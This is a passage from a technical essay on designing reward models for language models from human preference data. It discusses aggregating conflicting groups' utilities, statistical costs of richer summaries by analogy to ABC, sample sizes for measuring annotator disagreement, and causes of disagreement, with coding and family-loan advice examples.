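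The two groups' utilities in Population One form such a set if we count one answer as better than another only when neither group objects. P, H and G are then all incomparable, because the groups rank every pair in opposite orders. But H is better than a coin toss between P and G, because the majority values H and the coin toss equally, at 0.9, while the minority values H at 0.9 and the coin toss at 0.5. Mean utility also ranks H above the coin toss, by 0.90 to 0.78, but it ranks H above P too, which the majority would object to.

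The same idea applies to one person who is unsure how to weigh two criteria. Suppose the weight on kindness could reasonably be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on candour:

| Reply | Kindness | Candour | Total at weight 0.4 | Total at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Kind, slightly improved | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Candid | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

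The improved reply is better than the original at every weight, but whether either is better than the candid reply depends on the weight. A scalar reward with a weight of 0.5 would score the improved reply 0.02 higher than the candid one. With a KL penalty strength of 0.01 and a starting model equally likely to give either reply, training would turn that gap into odds of about 7 to 1 in favor of the improved reply.

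Letting people abstain or asking them about each criterion would record this kind of uncertainty, but the language model still has to respond. It could offer both replies or ask what sort of feedback the person wants. If it can give only one reply, its developers need a rule for choosing. They also have to decide which weights are reasonable. If they narrowed the range to between 0.48 and 0.52, the improved reply would be better than the candid one at every weight, so the two would become comparable.

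## Choosing how detailed a summary to keep

Scores for groups, individuals or attributes support decisions that a single average can't, but they need data that ordinary comparisons don't provide. A developer can choose between summaries by starting from the decision and working backwards:

1. State the decision that the reward has to support.
2. Find the least detailed summary that is enough to make it.
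3. Check whether the planned labels can identify that summary.
4. Test whether something simpler would lead to a different decision.

The steps draw on published results, but the procedure as a whole is a suggestion rather than an established method. Applied to five common goals, it gives:

| Goal | Least detailed summary | Data that can identify it | Sign that something simpler fails |
|---|---|---|---|
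| Highest average utility from one policy | Mean utility of each answer | Ratings on a common scale, or choices linked by person and a correct model of wavering | Average ratings rank answers differently from the Bradley–Terry reward |
| Few people get an answer they find worthless | A low quantile of each answer's utilities | Several people's ratings of each answer | Answers with equal means differ in their share of low ratings |
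| Fairness to the worse-off group | Mean utility for each group | Ratings on a common scale, with group membership | The answer with the best overall mean leaves one group far behind |
| A policy that no other policy beats by majority | Table of pooled win rates | Comparisons of every relevant pair | A preference cycle remains as more people vote |
| Personalised answers | Scores for each person | Many choices from each person | People disagree with one another much more than with themselves |

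The first three goals depend on comparing utilities between people. Personalising doesn't, because the developer only compares answers for the same person.

The fourth step matters because a summary can fit badly and still lead to the right decision. Population One's scores give inaccurate win rates, but if the goal is a policy that no other beats by majority, both the scores and the full table lead to P, so the full table isn't worth keeping.

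### The cost of extra summaries in ABC

In ABC, each added summary can preserve more information about θ but makes simulated data harder to match. If an analyst compares q summaries and accepts simulations within a small tolerance h, the chance of acceptance is roughly proportional to h^q. Under this approximation, halving the tolerance halves the number of accepted simulations with one summary and divides it by 1,024 with ten.

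A wide tolerance causes a different error. Sisson and colleagues show that accepting imperfect matches biases the estimated likelihood by an amount proportional to h². The bias isn't proportional to h because mismatches in opposite directions cancel to a first approximation. With n simulations, the mean squared error is therefore roughly

h⁴ + 1/(n h^q)

ignoring constants. The first term is the squared bias and the second is the random error from having few accepted simulations. The best tolerance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(q + 4)), which gives the rate that Prangle reports, a mean squared error of order n^(−4/(q + 4)).

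The typical error is the square root of this. To halve it, an analyst needs about 5.7 times as many simulations with one summary, 16 times as many with four, and 128 times as many with ten. Ordinary Monte Carlo estimation, which averages random draws without matching, needs four times as many. *The Rate of Convergence for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2013) points out that ABC converges more slowly than this even with one summary. Prangle cautions that the rate holds when simulations are many and the tolerance is small, and may not be exact for wider tolerances.

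An extra summary can also make an estimate worse when the model is wrong. Sisson and colleagues fit a Poisson distribution to the counts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The mean, 1, is sufficient for the Poisson parameter. The counts have a standard deviation of about 2.2, but a Poisson distribution with mean 1 has a standard deviation of 1. If simulations have to match exactly, matching the standard deviation as well as the mean doesn't change the estimate. With a tolerance of 0.3, it pulls the estimate upwards, towards values that would explain the large standard deviation.

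Nunes and Balding, who proposed the entropy rule for choosing summaries, also suggested a method that accounts for both kinds of error. The analyst simulates datasets similar to the real one, runs ABC on them with each candidate set of summaries, and keeps the set that best recovers the known parameters. Prangle describes this as close to a gold standard, though it can require a huge amount of computation. A developer could similarly invent populations with known utilities, simulate the planned labels, and check which reward model leads to the best decisions.

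### Do richer reward models have a similar cost?

Reward models are plausibly similar, though this is an analogy rather than a published result. A reward model with more outputs needs more labels to estimate each one, and training can exploit errors in any of them.

For example, suppose ten answers are equally good, and the errors in their estimated scores are independent and normally distributed. The answer with the highest estimate is then overrated by 1.54 standard errors on average. If a developer divides the same labels equally among ten groups and scores each group separately, every standard error becomes about 3.2 times as large. The top answer for each group is overrated by about 4.9 of the original standard errors on average, and a language model trained on those scores would learn to produce that answer.

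The ABC rate doesn't apply to reward networks. A reward network doesn't have to match whole datasets, and labels for one output can help train the others, so the penalty for extra outputs could be much smaller.

Experiments give mixed support for the parallel. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained several reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. They measured how often each model predicted individual annotators' choices, and how well it detected pairs on which annotators had strong, opposite preferences. The detection score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a pair people agree on, so 0.5 is chance:

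| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Gaussian, trained only on which answer won | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Gaussian, trained on strength of preference and ties | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probabilities for ratings from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

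Adding a variance lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points when the labels recorded only winners, but did not lower it when they also recorded ties and the strength of each preference. The more accurate Gaussian model also allowed for correlation between the two answers' scores, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The Bradley–Terry results also show that a small reward gap is a poor sign of disagreement, since using it to detect divisive pairs worked slightly worse than chance.

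Other results are evidence against the parallel. Wang and colleagues found that their diffusion reward model matched or beat ArmoRM with the same training data and underlying language model. *RE-PO* (2025) adds less detail, with just one reliability parameter for each of MultiPref's 227 annotators. Used with DPO, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.7% to 41.1% for one model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for another.

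Estimating extra parameters still requires enough data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also estimated a reliability score for each MultiPref annotator. The average was 0.65, but some scores were below 0.4, mainly because those annotators had labelled too few examples for a stable estimate. A low score may therefore reflect too little data rather than an unreliable annotator.

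The number of outputs a reward model has seems to matter less than whether the labels contain the information needed to estimate them. A developer who already collects graded preferences can add a variance output with little extra work.

### How many labels it takes to understand disagreement

Before choosing a summary, a developer needs to know what kind of disagreement the labels contain. Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule based on τ, which measures persistent disagreement, and α, the share of responses that favour neither answer. If α is above a chosen threshold, the developer asks further questions. If only τ is above its threshold, the developer personalises. If neither is, the developer treats disagreement as noise and averages it out.

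They also prove how much data is enough to make the right decision. Let Γ be the smallest distance between either quantity and its threshold, and let δ be the permitted chance of error. For one pair of answers, these numbers suffice:

- ordinary labels: (128/Γ²) × ln(6/δ)
- pairs of labels from the same person: (32/Γ²) × ln(6/δ)
- labels with abstention allowed: (2/Γ²) × ln(6/δ)

With a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that comes to about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,300 repeat pairs and 960 labels with abstention allowed. Measuring α takes the fewest labels because the developer only has to count abstentions. Estimating τ means subtracting the square of one estimate from another, and both estimates contribute error.

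These are upper bounds on the data needed. The proof uses an inequality that holds for any responses within a fixed range, however variable they are, so far less data will usually be enough. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulation, the margin was 0.13, for which the bounds are about 36,000 ordinary labels and 9,100 repeat pairs, but they used 512 labels and at most 64 pairs. For a pair with a 70% win rate, a standard normal approximation suggests that about 1,000 ordinary labels, 500 repeat pairs and 100 labels with abstention would be enough for a margin of 0.1.

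Even that would be impractical for every pair, because it takes 2,100 judgements. Studying one pair for each of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 prompts would take about 69 million. Small samples also introduce a bias. Saravanan and colleagues calculate that the simplest estimate of τ is too low by (1 − μ²)/n on average, where μ is the overall direction of preference and n is the number of ordinary labels. For a 70% win rate and ten labels, the bias is 0.084, nearly the whole margin, but a simple correction removes it.

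Developers therefore have to combine evidence from many queries. Since τ is twice the difference between two disagreement rates, its average over a set of queries is twice the difference between the average rates. A developer could take 1,000 requests for the same kind of advice, have two people compare a pair of answers to each request, and ask one of them to repeat the comparison later. With those 3,000 labels, the developer could estimate the average τ to within about 0.09, with 95% confidence.

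But an average can hide differences between queries. An average τ of 0.35 could mean that every query is moderately divisive, or that half are very divisive and the rest aren't divisive at all. Sorting queries by the likely cause of disagreement would help.

### Why annotators disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic differences from random ones. Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in two datasets of chatbot answers. They counted a pair of answers as divisive if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

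They developed a list of causes from 100 divisive examples in each dataset and reported how often each cause appeared. One example could have several:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Choice between two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
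| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. But the researchers assigned the causes of disagreement by their own interpretation, and they agreed with one another only moderately. They also had no repeated labels, so they couldn't tell how much of the disagreement would persist.

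The remedy depends on the cause of the disagreement. If people disagree about length, the developer can score length separately and let users choose. If the request is ambiguous, the model can ask what the person meant, although automated judges may give it lower scores for doing so. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a language model acting as judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked for clarification.

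Rates of disagreement for different types of task are harder to find. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement as a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.897 for coding, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.896 for general requests and 0.857 for tasks in languages other than English. But these figures were calculated after keeping the three most similar judgements of each pair and discarding pairs on which those three still differed widely, so they don't show that people agree about coding more than about anything else. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.268 on the original MultiPref labels.

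### A coding answer

When someone asks for a function that sorts a list of dates and the goal is code that works, a pass or fail from a set of tests is enough, and the developer doesn't need human preferences to get it. The main risk is that the tests miss a case, which more detail about people's preferences wouldn't fix.

Programmers can disagree even about code that works. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, asked 73 experts to compare 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that differed in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. Three experts judged each pair. In one pair of programs that calculated Fibonacci numbers, two experts preferred the version with few comments, and the third strongly preferred the version with many.

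If style affects users' choices among working programs, the developer can add a score for each aspect of style and apply it only to code that passes the tests. A user's settings or a project's conventions can determine the weights. In a separate survey by Mokhova and colleagues, 25 programmers confirmed that project and company requirements influence all four preferences, so one person may want different styles in different projects, which a permanent score for each person would not capture.

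The developer would have to collect those preferences from people. When Mokhova and colleagues had five language models rate the same pairs, most gave ratings at the ends of the scale far more often than the experts did. GPT-5's ratings were closer to the experts' in overall distribution but still differed greatly on individual pairs. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that larger models and worked examples improved predictions of disagreement, but no more than training small models on a few thousand human labels did.

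### Contested advice

Suppose someone asks whether to lend money to a brother who has failed to repay loans before. One answer advises refusing, and another suggests lending a small amount. No test can settle which is better, and an average score could hide strong objections to either. Keeping a separate score for each person makes sense only if people's preferences last.

The available evidence suggests that many don't. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied preferences about how chatbots use remembered information about a user. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% when the original preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. Two different people can disagree at most half the time on average, so if people reverse 32% of their own choices, τ can be at most 2 × (0.50 − 0.32), or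 0.36.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of ratings that the same person gave to the same or similar content on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, and 35.7% of pairs from PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another.

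Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical PRISM content. They attributed 57% to people having no real opinion and 32% to people forming a preference on the spot from what came to mind. They attributed every inconsistency about generic content, such as greetings, to the lack of a real opinion, while preferences formed on the spot were more common when the content involved values. These percentages describe only ratings that changed by at least 15 points, so they don't show that most preferences are unreal.

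Removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings. The link between consistency and higher ratings may come partly from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering improves reward models.

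Even when annotators disagree consistently, they may be reading the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, the remedy is a clearer question rather than personalisation.

Clearer criteria can produce much more agreement. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters used a shared rubric to score 4,134 responses from a benchmark of advice by language models. Their scores matched exactly 81% to 88% of the time, depending on the measure, and were within one point of each other more than 97% of the time. This shows that people can agree on whether advice meets a written standard, though they may still disagree about whether they want advice written to that standard.

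For the loan question, the developer could first clarify the instructions and repeat some comparisons to see which disagreements remain. If most disappear, one shared score is probably enough. Personal scores become worthwhile if the disagreements remain, the model can learn about the user, and each person supplies enough labels. *Community Alignment*, a dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has a median of 26 conversations per annotator, compared with 6 in PRISM. That might be enough to learn a few weights for each person, such as one for how direct they like advice to be, but not a separate reward model.

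If every user has to get the same answer, the developer instead needs ratings and a limit on how many people may find an answer unacceptable. The model could also ask whether the brother's need is urgent and whether the person can afford to lose the money. No reward model can supply those facts, and the right advice may depend more on them than on which answers people prefer.
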